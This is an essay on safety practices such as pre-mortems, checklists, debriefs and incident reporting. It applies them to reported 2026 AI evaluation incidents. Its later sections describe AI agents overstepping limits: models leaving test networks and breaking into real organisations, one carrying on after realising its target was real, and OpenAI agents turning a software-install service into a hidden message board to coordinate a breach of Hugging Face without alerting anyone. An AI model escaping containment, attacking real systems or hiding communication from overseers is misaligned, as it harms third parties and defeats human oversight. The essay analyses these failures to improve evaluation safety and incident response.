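Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied fire commanders, devised the pre-mortem because people who see a weakness in a plan often keep quiet about it. In the version described in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), the leader tells the team that its project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, especially those they would normally be too tactful to raise. They take turns reading out one reason each until they have recorded them all, and the project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. In one session, a man who had sat silently through a long meeting about military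 software said the software would take hours to run on some laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

Collins points out in *The premortem* that people in a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened, and that the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein wrote that the study had found that imagining this "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", but the paper does not support the word "correctly". Writers on management often use the same number to claim that premortems make people 30% better at foreseeing why projects fail, which the paper does not support either.

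Mitchell and her colleagues also varied separately two features that a pre-mortem combines: whether an event is in the past or the future, and whether it is certain. Certainty strongly affected how people explained the event, while timing made little difference. This suggests that a leader should say flatly that the project has failed, and that asking people to picture next year adds little.

Two later experiments reviewed by Collins provide more evidence on whether the technique is useful. In one, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak, and those who did a pre-mortem lost about twice as much confidence in the plan as those who listed pros and cons. In the other, Gallop and Bischoff (2016) gave teams of experienced programme managers and engineers 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new fuse. Judges found that the pre-mortem teams listed more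 risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams did. The pre-mortem teams were also better at spotting serious problems that planners had missed in the real project behind the exercise. This second experiment is the best evidence that a pre-mortem produces better reasons as well as more of them, though it covers only one scenario.

Contractors at American nuclear sites have also adopted pre-mortems. EFCOG, an association of companies that run US Department of Energy facilities, reviewed 39 of them at the Savannah River nuclear site and judged them very helpful for finding risks. However, EFCOG was assessing a practice that its own members used.

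Teams find it harder to act on a pre-mortem list than to write it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, which listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet surprisingly few teams made their games simpler. People may also choose comfortable explanations. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) found that pre-mortems reduced overconfidence but led people to blame bad luck or the weather more than their own skill or effort. A manager could require the list to include at least one cause that the team controls, and name someone to change the plan before work begins.

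Rehearsal in a simulator exposes problems that people cannot find by talking, such as two crew members each expecting the other to call for help. It also lets researchers study emergencies that are too rare for an ordinary trial. Alexander Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-theatre teams through 106 simulated crises. Teams missed 23% of the life-saving steps when they worked from memory and 6% when they had a checklist for the crisis.

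Rehearsal loses its value when the crew knows what is coming. People in a simulator usually expect a disaster, so they are more alert than usual. *Slowing Down in the OR* (2010), from the hospital safety publisher Patient Safety Solutions, suggested adding subtler changes to simulations to see whether teams notice that a routine case has stopped being routine. It was still unclear whether people could learn to notice this.

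### During the job: checklists, read-back and the planned slow-down

A checklist guards against leaving out a step that everyone knows, which a skilled person working from habit can do without noticing. Airline crews commonly set the controls from memory, then stop and confirm the important settings together.

The confirmation can become automatic too. In August 1988, the crew of Delta flight 1141 went through their checklist before taking off from Dallas. When the flight engineer called out the flaps, the first officer gave the standard reply, stating the flap setting and that the light was green. But the flaps, which help an aircraft fly at low speed, were not extended. The aircraft crashed just after leaving the ground, and 14 people died.

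The best-known trials concern the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, which theatre staff use before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm the patient's identity and the operation, introduce themselves by name, discuss what might go wrong and count the instruments. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) tried it in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared results before and after hospitals across Ontario adopted surgical checklists.

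| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before / after | 3,733 / 3,955 | 109,341 / 106,370 |
| Deaths before / after | 1.5% / 0.8% | 0.71% / 0.65% |
| Complications before / after | 11.0% / 7.0% | 3.86% / 3.82% |

The small changes in Ontario could easily have been due to chance. One likely explanation for the difference is how hospitals introduced the checklist. In the eight-hospital study, local teams trained the staff, and observers collected data in the theatres. Ontario's government required hospitals to report how often they used a checklist, and the hospitals reported using one almost every time. Lucian Leape, a surgeon who helped found the study of patient safety, argued in a commentary on the Ontario results that many staff had probably not actually used it.

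Factors other than the checklist may explain the earlier success. Death rates in Ontario were already low, which left less room for improvement, while the fall in deaths in the eight-hospital study was clearest at the poorer sites. Staff in that study may also have taken more care because they were being watched. Neither study had a control group. The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so they do not prove that the checklist was useless.

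Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) used a stronger design in two Norwegian hospitals, where surgical departments started using the checklist in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Together, the trials suggest that a surgical checklist helps when it leads people to check things and talk to one another, and that a government cannot make this happen just by requiring a form.

Read-back guards against mishearing. The person who receives an instruction repeats it, and the person who gave it listens and confirms or corrects it. Joan Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) asked hospital laboratory staff to request a read-back when they telephoned results to wards. In 822 calls, listeners got 29 results wrong, about one in 28, and the callers corrected them on the spot. Read-back fails when the person who gave the instruction has stopped listening or hears what they expect. It also confirms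 only the words, so two people can agree that a computer is "isolated" when one means that it has no internet connection and the other means that it cannot reach the company's own network.

A planned slow-down prompts experts to think differently, which nothing did for the chess players. For *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010) interviewed 28 surgeons, then spent 147 hours watching five surgeons who specialised in the liver and nearby organs. At critical moments, some stopped altogether to look at a scan or ask a colleague. Others had the music turned off, dropped out of a conversation or made a slight adjustment while carrying on. The change was mainly in their attention, so their hands did not always slow down.

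Most of the surgeons disliked the suggestion that they ever worked on autopilot, and said they kept some watch on the situation even during easy stretches. But they recognised what Moulton and colleagues call drifting, in which surgeons stay in automatic mode when they should leave it, and then make errors or have near misses.

The companion paper, *'Slowing down When You Should'* (2010), draws the most useful distinction for other fields, between unplanned and planned slow-downs. Surgeons make some slow-downs when something surprises them, such as a tumour stuck to surrounding tissue. They plan others before the operation, because a step is always delicate or because the patient's scan shows something odd. Surgeons can respond to a surprise only if they notice it, but a planned slow-down happens even when everything looks normal, so it is safer for work in which the warning signs are unknown.

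The evidence on slowing down is weaker than the evidence on checklists. The researchers chose surgeons with a reputation for good judgement and did not test whether slowing down improved patients' results. The review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* raises the harder question of how an expert knows when to slow down. Planned slow-downs are also easy to skip on a busy day. Surgeons interviewed by Leung, Luu and Regehr (2012), in *First, do no harm*, admitted that pressure to get through more work affected their decisions during operations.

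### After the job: the debrief

In a debrief, the team compares what it expected with what happened, works out why they differed and decides what to change. It does this soon after the work, before people forget the moments when they were confused. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 sets of results and estimated that debriefs improve performance by about 25% on average.

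Teams that debrief only after bad days never learn whether a good result came from skill or luck. Debriefs also turn into congratulations, or into a list of actions that nobody owns. Writing down expectations beforehand makes this less likely, because people otherwise tend to remember having expected whatever happened.

### The open connection in Anthropic's evaluations

In 2026, a case at Anthropic showed what can happen when a team skips these checks. AI companies use "capture-the-flag" exercises to measure how well a model can break into computers. Evaluators hide a piece of information on one machine in a made-up network and tell an agent on another machine to retrieve it. They often run the model without the safeguards that customers' versions have, to measure its full ability. The exercise is therefore safe only if the agent cannot leave the network.

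Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models broke into the systems of three real organisations during exercises run with Irregular, an outside testing firm. The test environments were connected to the internet, but Anthropic had assumed they were not and had told the models so. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, but did not explain what each company had believed.

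Neither company had carefully tested every route to the internet before the exercises began. Nobody watched the logs closely enough to see the connections as they happened, or read the transcripts or network records thoroughly enough afterwards. In one exercise, the fictional company the model had to attack had the same name as a real website. The instructions did not list which systems were off limits, because everyone thought the model could reach nothing else.

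The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic found it in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day, it had identified all three incidents, which involved six runs. The two affected organisations that it managed to contact had not noticed anything.

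Anthropic therefore had the evidence in its own records for up to three months, and found it within two days of looking. The comparison is a little unfair to the evaluators, because the reviewers in July knew what to search for. But whether an agent has left its test network is a basic question for anyone running such tests, and the evaluators could have asked it without another company's accident to prompt them.

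Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. That is its own assessment, though it was discussing an outside review with METR. Either way, there was clearly an operational failure, because two organisations shared responsibility for one safety barrier and neither had confirmed that it was there. Anthropic said it would monitor transcripts continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check its suppliers more rigorously.

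### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose four people at an AI company are about to test a new agent on 40 capture-the-flag exercises, using a network that a supplier built. They have done this many times, and the supplier says the network is the same as before.

Each person first writes down a prediction without seeing the others'. The team leader expects the agent to solve 18 exercises and would be surprised by fewer than 14 or more than 22. Everyone also estimates the chance that the agent will try to contact an address outside the network. The leader says 2% and the engineer says 20%, so they discuss why at the briefing. The engineer has noticed that the new agent searches more widely when it gets stuck, whereas the previous agent usually gave up.

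The leader then runs a short pre-mortem, asking the team to imagine that the agent has broken into a real company. Someone suggests that the supplier left a connection open. The leader asks what the team itself did wrong, because volunteers in Gandhi's study preferred causes outside their control. A colleague answers that they accepted the supplier's word, and the team turns that answer into a task.

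A second engineer, who did not set up the test, now checks the isolation. She works from the machine the agent will use and tries to reach an outside address by every route she can think of, including the service that installs software. A request that appears to fail may still have gone out, with only the reply lost, so she asks the supplier to check the network's outer boundary for traces of her attempts. On the call, she reads back what she has understood so that the supplier's engineer can correct any of three specific claims: "No machine in this network can reach the internet, your firewall enforces that, and you changed nothing this week." She also searches for the fictional company's name to see whether a real company has it.

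The team also writes down when to halt. If any machine contacts an address that is not on the approved list, the software will cut the connection, stop every run and call a named person. Nobody has to decide first whether the contact was harmful, because people who are keen to finish will find innocent explanations. The team can't rely on the agent's judgement instead. In Anthropic's incidents, one model stopped after it realised that its target was real, but another realised this and carried on.

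A rule this strict will cause false alarms, for example when a program checks for a harmless update. The team should investigate each alarm and either block the program or add its address to the list with a written reason. If people just restart the runs, they will soon do it without checking what caused the alarm.

The team plans to pause for an hour after the first five exercises, even if they go well, so that two people can read the transcripts and the network log. A fault in the setup would probably affect many exercises, so it is worth checking for one before the other 35 begin.

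Reading a random sample of transcripts works well for finding common problems but usually misses rare ones. Anthropic's six runs were among 141,006. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and staff would have needed to read more than 15,000 for an even chance. A team therefore needs software to search every transcript and network log for known signs of trouble, such as an outside address. People can then read the runs it flags, along with a random selection that may reveal problems nobody thought to search for.

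When the runs finish, the team compares the results with its predictions. The agent has solved 31 exercises, far more than anyone expected. The agent may be better than they thought, but it may also have found the answers somewhere or exploited a fault in the scoring. The team should find out which is true before it reports the number. If the agent is that good, the team should also recheck the isolation.

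The team can't tell much from one test about who predicts well, but it can score predictions over many tests. The score for each yes-or-no prediction is the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the agent did try an outside address, the leader's 2% scores 0.96 and the engineer's 20% scores 0.64. Someone who always says 50% will average 0.25, so a person who does worse than that over many tests should stop trusting their intuition about such events. Scoring gives evaluators some of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought reliable intuition requires.

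All this might take four people an extra day. No one has published a trial showing that it makes AI evaluations safer, and the case for it rests on evidence from other fields and on the gaps Anthropic found in its own work.

### Norms for research on AI safety

Evaluators' results often become research claims, such as that a new training method makes models less likely to deceive. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes eight principles for such claims, several of which put the practices above in writing. Researchers would register their hypotheses and planned analysis before starting the work (preregistration), report failures as well as successes, and keep a running list of assumptions and known gaps. For any major safety claim, at least one independent team would try to break the result.

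Navaie scales these duties to the stakes. Someone exploring an early idea would mainly have to label speculation as speculation and disclose conflicts of interest. Researchers whose claims help justify releasing a model would have to meet all eight principles, unless publishing some material would be dangerous. In that case, a named committee would record what it was withholding and set a date or condition for reconsidering the decision.

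Navaie also checked ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none of the ten cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to disprove its main claim. The sample is tiny and he did all the coding himself, but if independent checking were common, he would probably have found at least one example. A larger study with a second coder is under way.

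Navaie expects some researchers to comply only on paper, as the hospitals in Ontario may have done. He therefore wants journals and funders to inspect randomly chosen papers after accepting them, and to choose by lottery which important claims an outside team must test. Researchers then could not prepare one piece of work for inspection and neglect the rest. An uncertainty list that included no possible failures would count as a warning sign.

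These checks take time, and a company that was the only one to adopt them would fall behind its competitors. Navaie suggests that journals could make them a condition of publication, and that funders could set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets to pay people to try to refute prominent claims. He acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether his principles lead to better research.

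## How warning signs are caught or come to look normal

When careful checking turns up something odd, someone has to decide what it means. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. They reported it through United's new reporting scheme, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people aboard.

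A small anomaly can help prevent an accident only if someone notices it, reports it, works out what it means and changes something. The United crew's report led to all of these steps, but only inside one company. Warnings also fail when people investigate an anomaly seriously and decide that it is acceptable. This can do lasting damage, because people then judge the next anomaly against the last one they accepted.

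### Challenger's O-rings

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard as normal because nothing bad has followed it. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a history of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986.

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber rings called O-rings sealed each joint. The designers had assumed that hot gas would never reach the rings, but on the second flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them. Tests by engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, suggested that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal. Each joint also had a second ring in case the first failed, so they judged the risk acceptable.

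Vaughan found that the engineers and managers repeated the same steps for years: they saw a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched. Each time, they accepted a little more damage. After the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, they found soot that had blown past the first ring. On a flight that April, gas burned right through one ring and damaged the one behind it. NASA's booster managers then placed a formal constraint on launches, but waived it before every later flight.

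Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected to the reasoning about spare material. NASA had treated a ring eroded a third of the way through as having a safety factor of three. But the design called for no erosion, so any erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint.

On the evening before the launch, forecasters expected temperatures well below freezing. In a teleconference with NASA, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest earlier flight, because cold rubber seals slowly. Their evidence was patchy. They compared flights on which gas had damaged the rings or got past them, and one of these had launched at 75°F (24°C). Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, said the data did not support a temperature limit and asked whether Thiokol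 wanted him to wait until April.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw it was no use. A senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers then voted to launch and did not poll the engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and its crew of seven died.

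NASA normally expected a contractor to prove that its equipment was ready to fly, but Boisjoly told the commission that that evening the engineers had to prove it wasn't. This reversal can decide the outcome when the evidence is too weak for either side to prove its case. The engineers could have made a stronger case from records they already had. When the commission included flights without ring damage in the comparison, it found that all four launches below 65°F (18°C) had damaged the rings, compared with three of the twenty warmer launches.

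Vaughan rejects the popular explanation that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives. NASA had always demanded numbers, and the engineers had used numbers to justify accepting the earlier damage. Boisjoly put more of the blame on managers who wanted to keep to a schedule. On either account, the people in the teleconference knew about the O-rings and had discussed them for years. The senior officials who gave final approval did not know about the teleconference.

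Seventeen years later, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia after a piece of insulating foam broke off during launch and damaged its wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, although the design rules forbade it, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia investigators drew on Vaughan's work to explain why.

### Near misses that feel like successes

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested in 2008 whether people learn from near misses. Their volunteers, who included NASA staff, read about a manager who had made some questionable decisions on an uncrewed spacecraft project. The mission succeeded in one version, survived a serious fault only by luck in another, and failed in a third. The manager's decisions were the same in all three versions, but volunteers rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one, and much more highly than the one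 whose mission failed.

In another experiment, volunteers decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather, given the odds that a storm would damage it. Those who learned that the rover had already come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to drive, although everyone saw the same odds. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near miss had made the same probability feel less dangerous.

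They later found, with Matthew Cronin, that the way a near miss was described could reverse this effect. People who read that a hurricane had spared a house became less willing to protect it against the next one. If the description also drew attention to how close the damage had come, people became more cautious. These were mostly exercises on paper, with little at stake for the volunteers. Still, they suggest that an incident log should record how close an event came to causing harm. For example, the same event could be logged as "Test completed, no outside impact" or as "agents reached the internet and did nothing harmful there".

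### How little a clean record proves

An AI company with no serious failures so far may feel that its record speaks for itself. Suppose that each release has the same probability *p* of a serious failure, and that the releases are independent. The chance of *n* releases in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

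(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower than this upper bound, but the clean record alone cannot show that.

After 100 clean releases, the bound is about 3%. After ten it is about 26%, though the shortcut gives 30% because it is less accurate for small numbers. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch, so its record was compatible with losing up to about 12% of flights. Feynman reported that some NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. They would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support that from the record alone. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1.5%.

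The calculation assumes that conditions stay the same. A new AI model breaks this assumption, because it may be able to do things its predecessors could not, and people may give it more freedom to do them. If nothing carries over from earlier models, the count restarts with each model, and after a single clean release the bound is 95%. In practice, some things do carry over, such as staff, tests and safeguards. But the company needs evidence, separate from the number of earlier releases, that the new model resembles the old ones in the ways that matter.

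The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations would have counted as clean for up to three months.

### What makes people report

After the TWA crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to report hazards and mistakes, but it could also take away their licences. In 1976 it had NASA, which has no power over pilots, collect the reports instead. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

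A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude, for example, sends NASA a written account of what happened. NASA's analysts may phone with questions. They then remove the pilot's name and mail back the part of the form that carried it, which serves as proof of reporting. The FAA cannot use the report to punish the pilot. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it still records the violation but waives the fine or suspension, provided the pilot reported within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and had no violation on record in the previous five years. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

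Pilots therefore have something to gain from reporting, and the FAA can still act against people who break rules on purpose. But because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports is a poor measure of how often something happens. A rise may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that more pilots trust the system.

Companies need a similar rule for their own staff. The psychologist James Reason described a "just culture", in which people know that they won't lose their job for an honest mistake but might for recklessness. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, later turned the idea into a scheme for managers. Under this scheme, managers should support someone who makes an ordinary slip and fix whatever made it easy, coach someone who has drifted into a risky shortcut without seeing the risk, and punish only people who knowingly took a serious and unjustifiable risk. Reason also proposed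 a substitution test, which involves considering whether another person with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation.

Sidney Dekker, who studies accidents, objects that someone has to decide where error ends and recklessness begins. That person is often a manager with an interest in the answer, and usually decides after seeing how badly things turned out. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments support this objection somewhat, since their volunteers judged identical decisions by their results. A company could reduce the problem by having people outside the team classify what someone did before learning the outcome.

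### Four mechanisms in AI companies

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) may be the first sustained attempt to apply Vaughan's idea to AI developers. It compares Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and identifies four mechanisms that let organisations drift towards disaster.

Under production pressure, the people who want to slow down have to prove their case. Past success gives false assurance, because people treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Structural secrecy, another of Vaughan's terms, means that the ordinary division of work keeps information from people who could act on it, without anyone deliberately hiding it. The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for which the FAA was responsible, and FAA managers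 overruled some of their own engineers who raised concerns.

Barkett and colleagues argue that these four conditions are now all present in AI companies. Competitors and governments push companies to move quickly. Companies treat good test scores and uneventful releases as reassurance about the next model. Safety researchers may report a problem without the authority to change the outcome, and several have left, saying publicly that their employers put products first. The companies also write, apply and enforce the safety policies meant to restrain them.

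The evidence for these mechanisms in older industries is fairly good. Besides the three cases, Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found similar drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The evidence about AI companies is thinner. Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof has shifted there as it did at NASA, and cite four works on AI races, superintelligence and cooperation between companies, three of them from 2018 or earlier. None appears to be a study of how a company decided to release a particular model.

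Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no "smoking gun". Researchers' departures and repeated changes to safety policies fit normalisation, but would also fit organisations learning under difficult conditions. Engineers could measure the damage to an O-ring, whereas it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is an anomaly. AI companies also employ large safety teams and talk about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did. Barkett and colleagues think that awareness will not be enough while the incentives stay the same, but concede that this is easier to assert than to verify. They chose their cases partly because investigators had documented those disasters thoroughly, so the cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster.

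Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell learning from normalisation by comparing successive versions of companies' published safety policies. Changes that follow new safety information and make limits clearer or stricter would suggest learning, while changes that follow competitors' moves and make the wording more permissive would suggest that companies are normalising risk. The comparison requires no inside access, but the researchers leave it for future work.

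### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows in more detail how warnings travelled inside one AI company. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, when its agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they had turned an internal service for installing software into a message board.

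In its technical report, published on 26 August, OpenAI gives the dates on which its staff saw signs of trouble:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw or learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the board during ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
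| 5 July | After an outage, responders found signs that someone had taken administrator control of the software service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led investigators to Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

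The agents carried out most of the break-in between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI learned of its own role about a week later. By then at least two groups of its staff had found the message board, one in May and one in June. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know that the board existed or how much it mattered. They treated the outage as a security flaw and closed it. Within about a day of the tests resuming, agents had found another way onto the internet.

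This looks more like structural secrecy than the gradual acceptance that Vaughan described. The July leaders could not have become used to something they had never heard about, and the episode lasted about six weeks, compared with more than four years for the O-rings. The decision on 27 June comes closer to normalisation, because responders had identified unexpected behaviour and let the test continue. Barkett and colleagues cite the incident when discussing false assurance, but it is better evidence of failed containment than of complacency after earlier successes.

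It is also unclear why the on-call staff thought the test could continue. Their rules may have covered intruders but not the company's own agents, or they may have underestimated what they saw. Reason's substitution test would help, but to use it an outsider would need to know what the staff had been told. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong commentary, criticises the company's report for containing essentially none of its employees' reasoning.

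The independent investigation does not fill this gap. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on behalf of METR. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. But their agreed scope left out the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repair, so the account of who knew what comes from OpenAI.

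OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the METR report. Wijk and colleagues say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment, but they used OpenAI's models for free in the analysis. They acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting choices. This is a reason to want investigators who do not depend on an invitation. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators.

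The agents could have raised the alarm. Some recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did so, according to the NPR report *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (WYSO, 2026).

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI accepts that it responded badly to the early signs. Its technical report says that, in hindsight, some of them "could have" triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, says they "should have" done so and names weaknesses in escalation as a contributing cause. The company paused some training and promised clearer rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may stop a run.

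The most important change may be that responders now have 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. This puts the burden of proof back on the people who want to continue. If such a rule had applied on 27 June, and someone had classed that alert as severe, uncertainty would have been a reason to stop.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence that they would catch a different one. Better monitoring also wouldn't solve the whole problem, since the June alert did reach people.

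### What outsiders learned, and when

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unidentified AI agent. OpenAI realised its connection to the attack on 20 July and announced its role the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not explained whether failures in its internal controls had allowed the attack.

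OpenAI described the message board at a security conference on 5 August and published its full report three weeks later. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report omitted the instructions researchers had given the agents. OpenAI did not respond to her question about this. By then, Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). More than 15 states had opened investigations by mid-September.

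Outsiders brought other incidents to light. In September, researchers reported that another group of OpenAI's agents, probably a separate one, had been leaving messages for one another on a German website since May. They wrote that OpenAI appeared to have known about the messages and had never disclosed them. OpenAI did not answer NPR's request for comment, so the claim that it knew rests on the researchers' account.

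Companies have few legal duties to disclose such events. According to WYSO, California requires them to report "critical" AI incidents but sets a high threshold. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* suggests that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, which was for internal research only.

### The Medicare portal

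OpenAI took much longer to tell Australia about another break-in. On 19 June, Australian time, one of its agents researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found the break-in while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, but the company did not notify the government until 10 September. That was 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after OpenAI discovered it.

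Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after OpenAI's email. Slow handling in Australia added to the delay, but OpenAI had also reported its own agent's actions through a channel meant for tips from the public.

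OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or personal information. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company's response "was not good enough". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He said the company had learned to notify people even when it had only partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email.

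OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) adds that the company is reviewing tests back to November 2025 and has promised to notify affected parties immediately in future. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving its models and Australian government websites.

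An affected organisation cannot start protecting itself until it hears about an incident, even if those reporting it reasonably want to understand it first. American aviation rules deal with this by requiring an airline to notify investigators of an accident immediately, but giving it ten days to send a written report. Australia's government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome such a requirement.

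## How challenge is voiced and heard

A reporting rule is of little use if the people who see a problem say nothing, or hint at it too politely to be noticed. Challenge means openly questioning a plan, a reading or a decision, whatever the rank of the person who made it. Airlines learned how hard this is from two crashes in the 1970s, in which junior crew members saw the danger but did not get the captain to act.

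### Tenerife and Portland

On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 stood in fog at the end of a runway in Tenerife while a Pan Am 747 was still taxiing along the same runway. KLM's captain, Jacob van Zanten, was the airline's chief 747 instructor and had recently examined his first officer. When van Zanten began to open the throttles, the first officer told him they had no clearance yet, so van Zanten told him to ask for it. The controller gave them the route to fly after take-off, but not permission to take off. Van Zanten started down the runway anyway, and this time the first officer did not tell him to stop.

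Seconds later, the flight engineer heard the Pan Am crew say they would report when they had left the runway. He asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was still on it. Captain van Zanten answered firmly that it was not, and the engineer said no more. The collision killed 583 people. Fog and a blocked radio message also contributed, and Dutch investigators gave more weight to misunderstandings over the radio than to the captain's status.

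In December 1978, United Airlines flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while the captain dealt with a landing-gear fault and had the cabin prepared for an emergency landing. The first officer and the flight engineer mentioned fuel several times, and the engineer warned that another fifteen minutes would leave them very low, but neither said that they had to land immediately. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten of the 189 people aboard. American investigators blamed the captain for not responding to his crew's warnings, but added that the other two had either failed to grasp the urgency or failed to convey it.

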